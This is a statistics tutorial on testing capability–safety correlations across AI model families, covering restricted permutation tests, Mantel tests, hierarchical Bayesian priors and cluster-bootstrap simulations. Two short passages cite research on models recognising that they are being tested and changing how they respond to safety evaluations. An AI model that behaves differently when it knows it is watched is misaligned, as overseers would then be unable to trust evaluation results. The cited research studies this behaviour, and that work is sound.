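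Yu and Hutson extended the method to ranks and simulated the two-line example. With 20 observations, the ordinary one-sided permutation test rejected a true null hypothesis 9.1% of the time, and the studentised version 5.0%. Both tests gave more false positives on raw scores with heavy tails. In DiCiccio and Romano's worst case, with 25 observations, the false-positive rate was 19.2% for the ordinary test and 10.2% for the studentised test. The R package *PermCor*, by Fang, Yu and Hutson, runs the studentised tests for both Pearson's and Spearman's correlation.

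A single unusual observation can make the ordinary and studentised tests disagree. DiCiccio and Romano tested the correlation between the numbers of sheep and cattle on 19 large Australian farms, and got a p-value of 0.039 from the ordinary test and 0.167 from the studentised test. One farm had by far the most cattle and also the fewest sheep, and the ordinary test overstates the evidence from that farm. Studentising can also lower a p-value. In a random subset of 30 people from a heart disease study, it lowered the p-value for a correlation between blood pressure and obesity from 0.091 to 0.009. The full data from 462 people showed a correlation of 0.23.

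The theory behind $\hat\tau$ assumes independent observations, so studentising in this way does not correct for model families. Correcting for them requires changing which scores the test can swap.

### Three restricted shuffles

Shuffling within families swaps safety scores only between models in the same family. The null hypothesis is that, within each family, safety is unrelated to capability. Anything that all the members share, such as a generally cautious approach to training, stays with the family in every arrangement. Families can differ in size and in how closely their members resemble each other, but the members of any one family must be exchangeable. A family that spans two generations of models may fail this condition. Shuffling Llama 2 and Llama 3 models separately solves this problem, but it reduces the number of arrangements for Meta's five models from 120 to 12.

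Block shuffling keeps each family's safety scores together and in order, for example from the smallest model to the largest, and pairs the whole set with another family's capability scores. The null hypothesis is that a family's set of safety scores is unrelated to which family's capability scores it is paired with. Any pattern that occurs within every family, such as larger models being safer than smaller ones, remains in every arrangement, so it can't produce a significant result by itself.

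The third scheme averages capability and safety within each family, then shuffles the averages across families. The null hypothesis is that the two averages are unrelated across families.

The earlier example of six models in three families of two shows how different the results can be. The pooled correlation is −0.83 and the family averages fall on a straight descending line, but within each family the more capable model is safer.

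| What trades places | Arrangements | Direction tested | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any models | 720 | Negative | 21/720 = 0.029 |
| Whole families | 6 | Negative | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| Family averages | 6 | Negative | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| Models in the same family | 8 | Positive | 1/8 = 0.125 |

These p-values are for a direction chosen before seeing the data. Without such a choice, even free shuffling gives a two-sided value of 0.058.

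Block shuffling gives some evidence of a negative relation and within-family shuffling gives some evidence of a positive one, but the two tests concern different parts of the same total. As in the earlier calculation of the pooled slope, differences between families contribute −16 to that total and differences within families contribute +1.5. Block shuffling changes only the between-family contribution. The real arrangement gives the most negative correlation of the six, so its p-value is 1/6. Within-family shuffling changes only the within-family contribution. The real arrangement is the only one of the eight in which all three families have a positive relation, so its p-value is 1/8.

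Free shuffling breaks up both parts. Its p-value is far lower because it shuffles six models separately, while block shuffling moves only three families. If models in the same family resemble each other, most of the 720 arrangements are much less likely than the real one even when capability and safety are unrelated, so the p-value of 0.029 has no clear meaning.

Shuffling within families can give a misleading p-value if the test uses the pooled correlation. In this example, the pooled correlation lies between −1 and −0.83 in all eight arrangements, and the original data give −0.83, the value closest to zero. A program that counts correlations at least as far from zero as the original would therefore count all eight and report p = 1. Subtracting each family's average from its models' scores before computing the correlation avoids this problem.

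Restricting the shuffles usually reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect, somewhat. In their 2015 paper, Winkler and colleagues simulated an effect in five families of three whose members were actually unrelated, so that free shuffling was a fair comparison. Free shuffling detected the effect in 45–48% of cases, block shuffling in 38%, and within-family shuffling in 35%. Combining block and within-family shuffling detected it in 47%. Five families of three allow 120 block arrangements, 7,776 within-family arrangements, and 933,120 when the two are combined.

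Combining the two tests doesn't always help. The six models have 48 combined arrangements, but eight of these give a correlation at least as negative as the observed one, so the p-value is still 1/6. The combined test also requires both sets of assumptions, and its null hypothesis is that there is no relation at either level.

### Families of unequal size

Block shuffling can only swap scores between families of the same size, because eight safety scores cannot be matched to three capability scores. In the 26-model panel, Mistral and TII can swap because they have three models each, and so can Google, 01.AI and DeepSeek, with two each. Alibaba, Meta and Databricks have no family of matching size, so their 14 models always keep their own safety scores. This leaves 2! × 3! = 12 arrangements. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/12, or 0.083, so the test cannot find any relation significant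 at the 5% level, however strong it is.

A researcher could make the families equal in size by keeping two models from each of the seven developers that have at least two. This would allow 7! = 5,040 arrangements but discard 12 models, and the researcher would have to fix the rule for choosing the two models in advance.

Shuffling within families avoids this shortage, because the panel allows about 1.4 billion arrangements. Alibaba's eight models alone contribute a factor of 40,320. But having many arrangements only makes the p-value less coarse. Within-family tests still rely on just seven developers, since Databricks has nothing to shuffle, and they can't show whether developers with more capable models also have safer ones.

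Family averages do address that question, and eight of them can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways. For N units without ties, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/N!, because only the perfectly rising and perfectly falling orders have rank correlations of 1 and −1. With raw scores, doubling the smaller one-sided p-value gives the same limit. Ties reduce the number of distinct arrangements and so raise the smallest possible p-value.

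| Families | Arrangements of the averages | Smallest two-sided p-value | Rank correlation needed for p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | Impossible |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | Impossible |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.00005 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 2.4 billion billion | negligible | 0.45 |

With five families, the test can therefore give a significant result at the 5% level, but only if the family averages are in perfect order. The sign-flip tests described earlier could not reach that level with five families. With eight, the correlation between averages still has to be at least 0.74. Averaging also discards the variation within developers, which is about 60% of the variation in capability ranks, and gives Databricks's one model as much weight as Alibaba's eight.

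Unequal family sizes also affect the averages. The average for a developer with one model has almost four times the variance of an average over eight models, given the between-developer and within-developer variances estimated for the capability scores. If safety scores behave similarly, small families tend to be extreme on both measures. This is another case of variables that are uncorrelated but not independent. Here $\tau$ is about 1.08, so the shuffled correlations would vary about 8% too little. This error is small compared with the effect of ignoring families. Studentising would correct some of it, although eight averages give only a rough estimate of $\tau$.

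Averaging within families loses much less information when the predictor is a property of the company, because it doesn't vary within families. MacKinnon and colleagues note that randomisation tests can work well in some cases where the wild cluster bootstrap fails. Suppose a researcher compares eight developers by whether they have published a safety policy. If four have one, there are 70 ways to assign the policies, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. If only one has a policy, there are eight ways, and the p-value can't be less than 0.125.

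### Other variables and graded relatedness

A correlation between capability and safety may exist only because both have risen over time. Shuffling the raw safety scores would be invalid here, because newer models would differ from older ones even if capability had no effect. The Freedman–Lane procedure shuffles residuals instead. The researcher predicts safety from release date alone, shuffles the prediction errors under whichever family restriction applies, and adds them back to the predictions. The researcher then regresses each set of artificial scores on both date and capability, and compares the t statistic for capability with the real one. The result is approximate because the prediction errors are estimates. DiCiccio and Romano showed that the procedure can go wrong even in large samples if the size of the errors depends on the predictors, and that a robust test statistic fixes this.

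Geneticists study people who are related to different degrees and can't be sorted into separate blocks. *Fast and powerful genome wide association of dense genetic data* describes an earlier approach that estimates the covariances between individuals and uses them to transform the measurements until they are exchangeable. The same could be done for AI models using the similarities described above, but the transformed data would be only as exchangeable as the estimated covariances are accurate.

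### Shuffling a table of similarities

Permutation tests also need care when each data point is a pair of models, as in Tieman and Markou's study of writing differences and shared mistakes. Freely shuffling the values for their 703 pairs would ignore the models that pairs have in common, just as resampling pairs would. It would also create impossible combinations of writing differences. If models A and B write almost identically, and so do B and C, then A and C can't be very different, but a free shuffle could easily assign them a large difference.

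The Mantel test shuffles models instead. It computes the correlation between matching entries in two square tables, one of differences in writing and one of shared mistakes, each with a row and a column for every model. Then it relabels the models in one table, moving each model's row and column together, and recomputes the correlation. Each relabelled table is internally consistent because it contains the same relationships under different names. Social scientists who study networks call the same idea the quadratic assignment procedure (QAP) and have extended it to regressions with several tables.

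Four models form six pairs. A free shuffle could arrange these pairs in 720 ways, but only 24 of those arrangements can be produced by relabelling the models. The smallest one-sided p-value is therefore 1/24 instead of 1/720.

The ordinary Mantel test still assumes that the models are exchangeable. Models from the same family tend to write alike and may also make the same mistakes, so a panel with several families can produce a significant result even if similar writing style doesn't predict shared mistakes among unrelated models. Researchers can rule out that explanation by relabeling models only within their own families. Each entry then still compares the same two families, or models within the same family, so the test measures only whether the result depends on which members of each family are compared. To test relations between families, researchers can average the entries for each pair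 of families and relabel the families, but the limits in the table above then apply again.

### Intervals and the size of a correlation

Like the wild cluster bootstrap, a permutation test can produce a confidence interval by keeping every candidate value that the test does not reject. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe this for experiments, where the researcher subtracts an assumed treatment effect from the treated units and tests whether any effect remains. For a slope, the researcher chooses a candidate value $b$, computes $y_i-b\,x_i$ for each model, and runs the permutation test on these adjusted scores. This gives an interval for the slope, not for the correlation.

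The interval has to use the same restricted shuffles as the test, so the same minimum p-value limits it. Block shuffling in the 26-model panel never gives a p-value below 0.083, so it cannot reject any candidate value at the 5% level, and the 95% interval is the whole number line. The same happens with within-family shuffling of the six models, where the two-sided p-value is never below 0.25.

A p-value reported without an interval is not a measure of how strong a correlation is, because the p-value also depends on the number of units. If all the models were exchangeable, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.39 among 26 models, but only 0.04 among 2,600. With three families, even perfectly ordered family averages give a p-value of 0.33.

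Zero is often the wrong value to test. Few people would have expected the correlation between MT-Bench and capability to be exactly zero. A tiny p-value would rule out zero but would not show that the true correlation is above the 40% cutoff that Ren and colleagues used.

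## How do hierarchical Bayesian models handle developers and base models?

A permutation test can show that a correlation is unlikely to be zero, but researchers usually also want to know how strong it is and how much it differs between developers. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates both together. The researcher writes equations for how developers, base models and chance could have produced the scores, then works out which values of the unknown quantities fit the data. This takes more assumptions than the earlier methods, and when there are few families, some of those assumptions strongly affect the answer.

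Each unknown quantity $\theta$ needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values were plausible before the data came in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the distribution of plausible values after seeing the data:

$$p(\theta\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\;p(\theta).$$

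A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, it isn't designed to capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Its reliability depends on the equations and the prior used to compute it.

### Building the model in stages

The starting point is the ordinary regression of safety on capability,

$$y_i=\alpha+\beta x_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

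which treats all the AI models as independent. The first extension gives each developer $d$ its own shift $a_d$, so that all of a developer's models can be safer or less safe than their capability predicts:

$$y_i=\alpha+a_{d(i)}+\beta x_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad a_d\sim N(0,\sigma_a^2).$$

Here $d(i)$ is the developer of model $i$. The shift is a random effect because the equation treats the eight developers' shifts as draws from one distribution, whose spread, $\sigma_a$, the researcher estimates. The residuals of two models from the same developer now have a correlation of $\sigma_a^2/(\sigma_a^2+\sigma^2)$, the residual intraclass correlation (ICC) from earlier.

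A second random effect, $c_k$, does the same for base models:

$$y_i=\alpha+a_{d(i)}+c_{k(i)}+\beta x_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad c_k\sim N(0,\sigma_c^2).$$

Two models with the same developer and base model share both random effects, and two with only one of these in common share only that effect. The equation is the same whether the groupings are nested or crossed. A third random effect could account for a shared teacher, as with DeepSeek's distilled models. Correlated draws based on a similarity matrix could also replace the independent draws, as in phylogenetic regression.

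In the 26-model panel, however, every chat model has its own base, so the data cannot separate the base-model effect $c_k$ from $\varepsilon_i$. Estimating $\sigma_c$ requires several models built on each of several bases.

The last stage lets the slope differ between developers:

$$y_i=\alpha+a_{d(i)}+c_{k(i)}+(\beta+s_{d(i)})\,x_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

The slope deviations $s_d$ have their own spread, $\sigma_s$, and may correlate with the shifts $a_d$. The main quantity is now $\beta$, the average slope across a population of developers. This analysis can include Databricks, which the one-slope-per-family tests had to leave out, because its single model helps to locate the average line even though one model can't give a slope.

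### Giving the family average its own slope

A random intercept relies on the assumption that the shifts $a_d$ are unrelated to capability. This assumption fails if developers with more capable models also spend more on safety training. The estimated slope then mixes the within-family and between-family slopes in proportions that depend on the residual ICC.

This is why the slope for the six models in three families moved from −0.56 to +0.28 when the assumed ICC rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The random-intercept regression weights the slope at each level by the variation in capability there (1.5 within families and 16 between them) divided by the residual variance at that level. With a total residual variance of 1 and an ICC of 0.5, the weights are 1.5/0.5 = 3 within families and 16/1.5 = 10.7 between them. With an ICC of 0.9, the weights are 15 and 8.4.

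The economist Yair Mundlak proposed a simple solution in 1978, which is to enter the family average of capability, $\bar x_d$, as a separate predictor:

$$y_i=\alpha+\beta_W\,(x_i-\bar x_{d(i)})+\beta_B\,\bar x_{d(i)}+a_{d(i)}+\varepsilon_i.$$

For the six models, this gives $\beta_W=+1$ and $\beta_B=-1$ whatever the ICC is. The researcher can reasonably combine the two estimates if they are similar, but with eight developers $\beta_B$ will usually be too imprecise to tell whether they are.

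When developers have only a few models each, their averages partly reflect which models they happened to release. With the variances estimated earlier for the capability scores and 3.25 models per developer, 64% of the variance of the averages comes from variation within developers. The slope fitted to observed averages is therefore a weighted average, with about 36% of the weight on the slope between developers' underlying levels and 64% on the within-developer slope. This matters for claims about developers in general, but not for claims about only the models actually released.

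### Two outcomes and two correlations

The two-outcome version avoids that problem by treating capability and safety alike, instead of using one to predict the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_i\\y_i\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\mu_x\\\mu_y\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}a^x_{d(i)}\\a^y_{d(i)}\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}e^x_i\\e^y_i\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each developer has a pair of shifts, one for capability and one for safety, and these correlate at $\rho_B$ across developers. Each AI model also has a pair of deviations from its developer's levels, which correlate at $\rho_W$. The researcher gets a posterior for both correlations. The pooled correlation follows from them and from the ICCs of the two scores, $I_x$ and $I_y$:

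$$\rho=\rho_B\sqrt{I_xI_y}+\rho_W\sqrt{(1-I_x)(1-I_y)}.$$

Capability has an ICC of about 0.15 in the panel. If safety had an ICC of 0.5, the pooled correlation would be $0.27\rho_B+0.65\rho_W$. With correlations of $\rho_B=-0.5$ between developers and $\rho_W=0.4$ within them, the pooled correlation would be only 0.12, and most researchers would report that safety is only weakly related to capability.

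### Scores from a finite test

A refusal rate measured on a limited number of prompts contains random error, which pulls its observed correlation with capability towards zero. Suppose that models' true refusal rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A test with 80 prompts would measure each rate with a standard error of 4.5 points, so a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as about 0.45. With 410 prompts, as in HarmBench, it would appear as 0.56.

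A measurement layer separates the true rate from the observed count. If a model refuses $r_i$ of $n_i$ prompts, then

$$r_i\sim\text{Binomial}(n_i,p_i),\qquad \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=y_i,$$

and $y_i$, now an unknown quantity, takes the place of the safety score in the equations above. For graded answers such as MT-Bench's, the researcher can instead treat the observed average as normally distributed around the true score with a known standard error. A fuller version adds a random effect for each question, since all the models answer the same ones.

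The binomial formula is wrong when a model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) saw this when they applied *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, to GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. They ran about ten attempts per task, and models mostly passed all of them or failed all of them. They therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, which gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean $p$ and concentration $\varphi$. The ICC between attempts at the same task is $1/(\varphi+1)$. With $\varphi=1$, the design effect for ten attempts is 5.5, so the ten provide about as much information as two independent attempts. The beta-binomial model predicted the GAIA data better than the binomial one.

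### Partial pooling by hand

Random effects pull each family's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the family's own data are weak. Take the five developers from the earlier example, whose slopes were 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.4, and suppose that each has a standard error of 0.3. The fourth developer's slope of −0.1 is the odd one out. If the overall mean $\mu$ is 0.5 and developers' true slopes vary around it with a standard deviation of $\tau$ (the $\sigma_s$ of the equations above), then the best estimate of that developer's true slope is

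$$\frac{-0.1/0.3^2+\mu/\tau^2}{1/0.3^2+1/\tau^2}.$$

Each source of information is weighted by one over its variance. With $\tau=0.2$, the developer's own slope has weight 11.1 and the overall mean has weight 25, so the estimate is 0.32. With $\tau=0.5$, the overall mean's weight falls to 4 and the estimate is 0.06. The estimate would be 0.5 if developers didn't differ at all and −0.1 if they could differ without limit. So depending on $\tau$, the same data can suggest that this developer is much like the others or that capability and safety are almost unrelated among its models.

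A larger spread $\tau$ also makes the average slope less certain. With five developers, the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{(0.3^2+\tau^2)/5}$, which is 0.13 when $\tau=0$, 0.16 when $\tau=0.2$ and 0.26 when $\tau=0.5$.

### What five families reveal about the spread

The five slopes themselves contain some information about $\tau$. Their squared distances from their average add up to 0.62. If the prior for the average slope is flat, the likelihood of $\tau$ is proportional to

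$$(\tau^2+0.09)^{-2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{0.31}{\tau^2+0.09}\right).$$

This peaks at a spread of about 0.25, but a spread of zero is still 70% as likely as the peak, and 0.5 is 62% as likely. Five slopes are therefore too few to show whether developers are identical or very different, so the estimated spread depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior on the spread $\tau$ | Posterior median of $\tau$ | Estimate for the fourth developer | 95% interval for the average slope |
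|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| Half-t (3 degrees of freedom), scale 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| Flat | 0.35 | 0.18 | −0.08 to 1.08 |

A half-normal prior is the right half of a normal curve centred on zero, so it favours small spreads and makes values far beyond its scale very unlikely. A half-t prior has a similar shape but a longer tail. The two hardly differ in this example, but they would if the data supported a large spread. With a scale of 0.5, the prior density at a spread of 2 is about 1/3,000 of the density at zero under the half-normal and 1/40 under the half-t, so strong data can override the half-t much more easily. The scale matters more than the shape here. Raising the scale from 0.1 to 0.5 widens the interval by half, and a flat prior widens it enough to include zero.

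Andrew Gelman's *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006) is the standard reference on this choice. Gelman recommends starting with a flat prior on the standard deviation, but warns that it tends to overstate the spread when there are fewer than about five groups. In that case he suggests a half-t prior whose scale rules out only absurdly large values. His example is the effects of coaching programmes at eight schools. The flat prior worked well with all eight, but with only three it gave substantial probability to unrealistically large differences between schools.

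For large $\tau$, the likelihood falls only as fast as $\tau^{-(G-1)}$, where $G$ is the number of families. So with three families, a flat prior on $\tau$ gives a posterior so spread out that its mean is infinite, and with two it gives no valid posterior. Gelman also argues against the inverse-gamma prior, once a common default, because its arbitrary constants can determine the result when the true spread may be close to zero.

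Correlations between random effects, such as $\rho_B$, need a prior too. The usual choice is the LKJ prior, named after Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe. For a single correlation, its density is proportional to $(1-\rho^2)^{\eta-1}$. Setting $\eta=1$ makes every correlation from −1 to 1 equally likely before seeing the data, while $\eta=2$ puts 95% of the probability between −0.81 and 0.81.

Even the uniform version noticeably shrinks the estimated correlation when there are eight developers. Suppose we could measure their levels without error and found a correlation of 0.6. The posterior would then centre on roughly 0.5 with $\eta=1$, 0.4 with $\eta=2$ and 0.3 with $\eta=4$. A researcher who reports a between-developer correlation from eight developers should therefore also report $\eta$.

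The posterior gives the probability that a slope exceeds a chosen value, which a p-value can't. With the half-normal prior of scale 0.5, there is a 71% probability that the average slope of the five developers exceeds 0.4. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) use the same approach in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* to compare the accuracy of two classifiers across many datasets, and report the probability that the difference is too small to matter in practice.

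### When the estimated spread is exactly zero

Many researchers fit random effects without priors, using restricted maximum likelihood (REML). REML picks the single value of the spread with the highest likelihood, after adjusting for the average being estimated from the same data. For the five slopes, it gives a spread of 0.25. It gives exactly zero whenever the slopes vary no more than their standard errors would predict.

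With few families, REML often estimates the spread in slopes between families as zero when it isn't. If the true spread is 0.2 and each slope has a standard error of 0.3, this happens about 50% of the time with three families, 40% with five and 17% with twenty. Even with a true spread of 0.5, it happens 10% of the time with five families. The software then treats the zero as certain, so it gives every family the same slope and calculates an interval for the average that is too narrow. A Bayesian posterior always includes some larger spreads, so its interval is wider.

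Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reports an estimate of this kind. Other researchers had tried to measure whether a language model recognises that it is being tested by comparing its internal activations on prompts that announce a test with those on ordinary prompts. Noël built 36 differently worded versions of this comparison and found that the wording could reverse the apparent relation between the resulting score and model size. A REML fit to seven models in three families put the variance between families at its lower limit. The interaction between family and wording, however, accounted for 9.3% of the total variance, which means that the families differed in which wordings gave them high scores.

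The zero is weak evidence that the families had the same average score, because there were only three families and one, Gemma, had a single model. Adding a fourth family sharply raised the estimated reliability of comparisons between families. But that family's models didn't overlap in size with the others, so Noël treats this result only as a sensitivity check.

When a regression has several random slopes, the equivalent failure is a singular fit. The software estimates that some combination of the random effects has no variance, for example because two of them correlate at exactly 1. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) asked nine models to translate Mandarin sentences after the prompt had given a familiar word a new meaning, to find out when a model would use that meaning. They tried letting the effects of sentence context, prompt framing and word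 frequency differ between models, but every such fit was singular. In their main experiment, this would have meant estimating 24 variances and covariances from nine models.

Wu and colleagues therefore reported a simpler regression, in which models differ only in their overall tendency to use the new meaning. It passed the check for singularity. A sentence that suited the new meaning multiplied the odds of its use by 8.26, with a 95% interval from 7.77 to 8.79. The interval is very narrow because the regression uses 54,000 responses and assumes the effect is the same in all nine models. But the effect varied, and was usually smaller in larger models. The interval is a reasonable summary for these nine models but gives little information about a tenth. With half-normal priors on the spreads, the researchers could have kept the varying effects, although with nine models the result would have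 depended on the priors.

### Checking a fit

The first check is a prior predictive check, done before fitting the model to the data. The researcher draws values from the priors, simulates scores from them and judges whether the results look plausible. An example in *HiBayES* shows the kind of problem this can reveal. Luettgau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. In log-odds, the scale used in their equations, each estimate is about 0.9 from the midpoint between them. But the prior on the spread between domains was half-normal with a scale of 0.1, which gives a spread above 0.2 less than a 5% chance. This prior hardly changes the two estimates, because each is based on more than a thousand answers. It would still keep the estimated spread well below what the two domains suggest, so a prediction for a third domain would be too confident.

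Other checks test whether the computation worked. Software usually can't calculate the posterior directly, so it runs several random walks, called chains, that visit values in proportion to their posterior probability. The statistic $\hat R$ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and should be very close to 1. The software also counts divergences, which are points where the numerical method became too inaccurate. These are common in hierarchical models because a spread near zero confines all the family effects to a tiny region. Writing $a_d=\sigma_a z_d$, where $z_d$ has a standard normal distribution, often prevents them.

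*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of reporting. It states every prior, including half-normal priors with scales of 1.0 for test items and 0.5 for training runs, and reports four chains of 4,000 draws with no divergences and $\hat R$ of at most 1.01.

The answer can depend on the priors even when the computation succeeds. For a panel of a few families, the researcher should repeat the main analysis with the scale of each spread's prior halved and doubled, and with each family left out in turn. The researcher should also show the prior and posterior for each spread side by side. If they look the same, the data have added almost no information about that spread. A posterior predictive check simulates new panels from the fitted model and compares them with the real one, for example on how far the most unusual developer lies from the others.

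Simulation-based calibration tests the whole procedure. The researcher draws a full set of values from the priors, simulates a panel with the real family sizes and capability scores, fits the model, and records where the true value ranks among the posterior draws. Over hundreds of repetitions, the true value should be equally likely to fall at any rank. Passing this test shows that the software and equations are correct on average over the prior. Measuring how often the intervals capture one particular true value requires separate simulations with that value held fixed.

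### What AI evaluations treat as random

Treating a factor as random lets a study generalise to new members of that factor, such as new questions or languages. Published AI evaluations have mostly done this for questions, tasks and languages. Some include a random effect for each AI model, but hardly any include one for the developer.

The examples in *HiBayES* cover one, two or four AI models. The four-model example has three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but it treats all four effects as draws from a single distribution. Luettgau and colleagues mention developers as a possible source of variation but do not model them. They also suggest calling two AI models equivalent when the credible interval of one lies completely inside that of the other. This rule is unsafe because an imprecise estimate has a wide interval, which can easily contain a narrow one. The probability that the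 difference is negligible, which Corani and colleagues compute, is a better basis for claiming equivalence.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the same software to question-answering benchmarks and a benchmark of multi-step tasks. Its hierarchical Bayesian estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful when data are scarce, but a strong prior also produces it, so it doesn't by itself show that the estimates are accurate.

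In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) asked why language models do better in some languages than in others. They tested seven models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Their hierarchical model included random effects for languages, language models and several interactions, with half-normal priors on the spreads of these effects. On tests of understanding, scores varied between languages with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Features such as script, language family and distance from English accounted for 79% of that between-language variance.

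The 63 languages are enough to estimate the spread between languages fairly well, but seven models are too few to do the same for the spread between models. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute 66.7% of the variance on the understanding tests to the identity of the model. The standard formula for a variance estimated from seven independent units, with the other components held fixed, implies that this share could be from about 45% to 91% in a wider population of models. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the seven models come from only four providers, three of which supplied two each.

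| Study | AI models | Factors treated as random | Effect for developer or family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 1, 2 or 4 | AI models, subject domains, tasks, difficulty levels | No |
| Uppadhyay and colleagues | 7 | Languages, AI models, interactions | No |
| *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* | 2 | Test items | No |
| Wu and colleagues | 9 | AI models, words, word categories, word pairings | No |
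| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 72 training runs | Test items, training runs | No |
| Noël | 7 | Prompt wordings, AI models, families | Yes, estimated at zero |

Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the small models in all 72 runs themselves, with three random seeds for each of 24 combinations of training conditions. Runs that differ only in their seed are draws from one distribution, which is much harder to argue for eight companies.

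The choice of random effects can also make a posterior too narrow. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* tested whether training a base model to follow instructions changed how it responded to being told that a request was part of a safety evaluation. It used 1,680 responses to 20 items. For refusals, a regression with standard errors clustered by item gave an effect of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.25, which is about at the threshold of significance. The Bayesian version gave an effect of 0.67 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.14, which is nearly five standard deviations from zero.

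The paper gives two reasons for the narrower posterior. The Bayesian version assumes a specific form for the differences between items, while clustered standard errors allow any form. It also uses a quick approximation to the posterior that understates the probability of extreme values. The assumed form is probably also too simple. Each item has a random intercept, so items can differ in how often they provoke a refusal, but the effect under test has to be the same for every item. If the effect varies between items, the 1,680 responses contain less information about the average effect than the regression assumes. A hierarchical model needs a random slope to allow for this variation, which clustered standard errors handle automatically.

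## How accurate are these methods with three, five, eight or twenty families?

Statisticians usually measure this accuracy by simulation. As in a placebo regression, they count how often a test at the 5% level finds an effect that doesn't exist. But they generate all the data themselves, so they can choose the number of families and how closely the members resemble each other. They can also get coverage from the same runs, because a confidence interval built from a test misses the true value exactly when the test rejects that value. If the false-positive rate is 20%, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 80% of the time.

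### The standard comparison

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, compared 13 tests on data with 5 to 30 groups of 30 observations each. The predictor and the error were each the sum of a shared group part and an individual part with equal variance, so both had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5. With 1,000 datasets per setting, a measured rejection rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

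| Test at the 5% level | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups | 30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, groups ignored | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| Random-effects standard errors | 13.0% | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| Cluster-robust standard errors (CV1) | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Jackknife standard errors (CV3) | 8.8% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap, standard error | 15.2% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
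| Cluster bootstrap, BCa | 16.1% | 10.6% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Cluster bootstrap, studentised | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Adding groups doesn't lower the false-positive rate of a test that ignores them. Moulton's factor for this design is 1 + 29 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 8.25, which predicts a rate of 49.5% for any number of groups.

Much of the error in the next few rows comes from using 1.96 as the significance cutoff. When Cameron and colleagues used 2.31, the cutoff from a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, the rates with ten groups fell to 8.2% for CV1, 5.4% for CV3 and 7.1% for the cluster bootstrap standard error. The BCa interval did no better than CV1, which fits the earlier point that the interval doesn't correct for narrowness.

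The wild bootstrap also did well when the size of the individual errors depended on the predictor. Its false-positive rate was 5.3% with five groups, compared with 20.8% for CV1 and 7.9% for the studentised cluster bootstrap.

Cameron and colleagues then tested the methods on real American wage data, with an invented law that took effect in half of the states. With six states, the wild bootstrap falsely found an effect of the law in 6.7% of runs. The cluster bootstrap found one in only 0.1% of runs with the standard-error version and 0.6% with the studentised version. Many resamples contained only one state with the law, or only one without it. The regression then fitted that state perfectly, which made the standard error far too small and produced many huge t statistics in the bootstrap distribution. A comparison of AI developers with and without a published safety policy would have the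 same problem if it covered only six developers.

In a version with individual workers, treating each state in each year as a separate cluster gave a false-positive rate of 44%, while clustering by state gave 15% with six states and 10% with ten. Treating each generation of a developer's models as its own family could also make the clusters too fine and raise the false-positive rate.

### Five families, and three

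The wild bootstrap's 5.4% false-positive rate with five groups is partly a coincidence. Webb reran the same design with 50,000 datasets and called such results deceivingly reliable. With five groups and two-point weights, the smallest correct p-value is 0.0625, so the test should never reject at the 5% level. Cameron and colleagues in effect placed tied results at the middle of their range, which gave the most extreme results a p-value of about 0.03. If there is no effect and the errors are symmetric, the real t statistic has a 1/16 (6.25%) chance of being the most extreme possible, so their test rejected the null hypothesis about that often. Webb's six-point weights allow rejections at the 5% level, with the 7% false-positive rate mentioned earlier.

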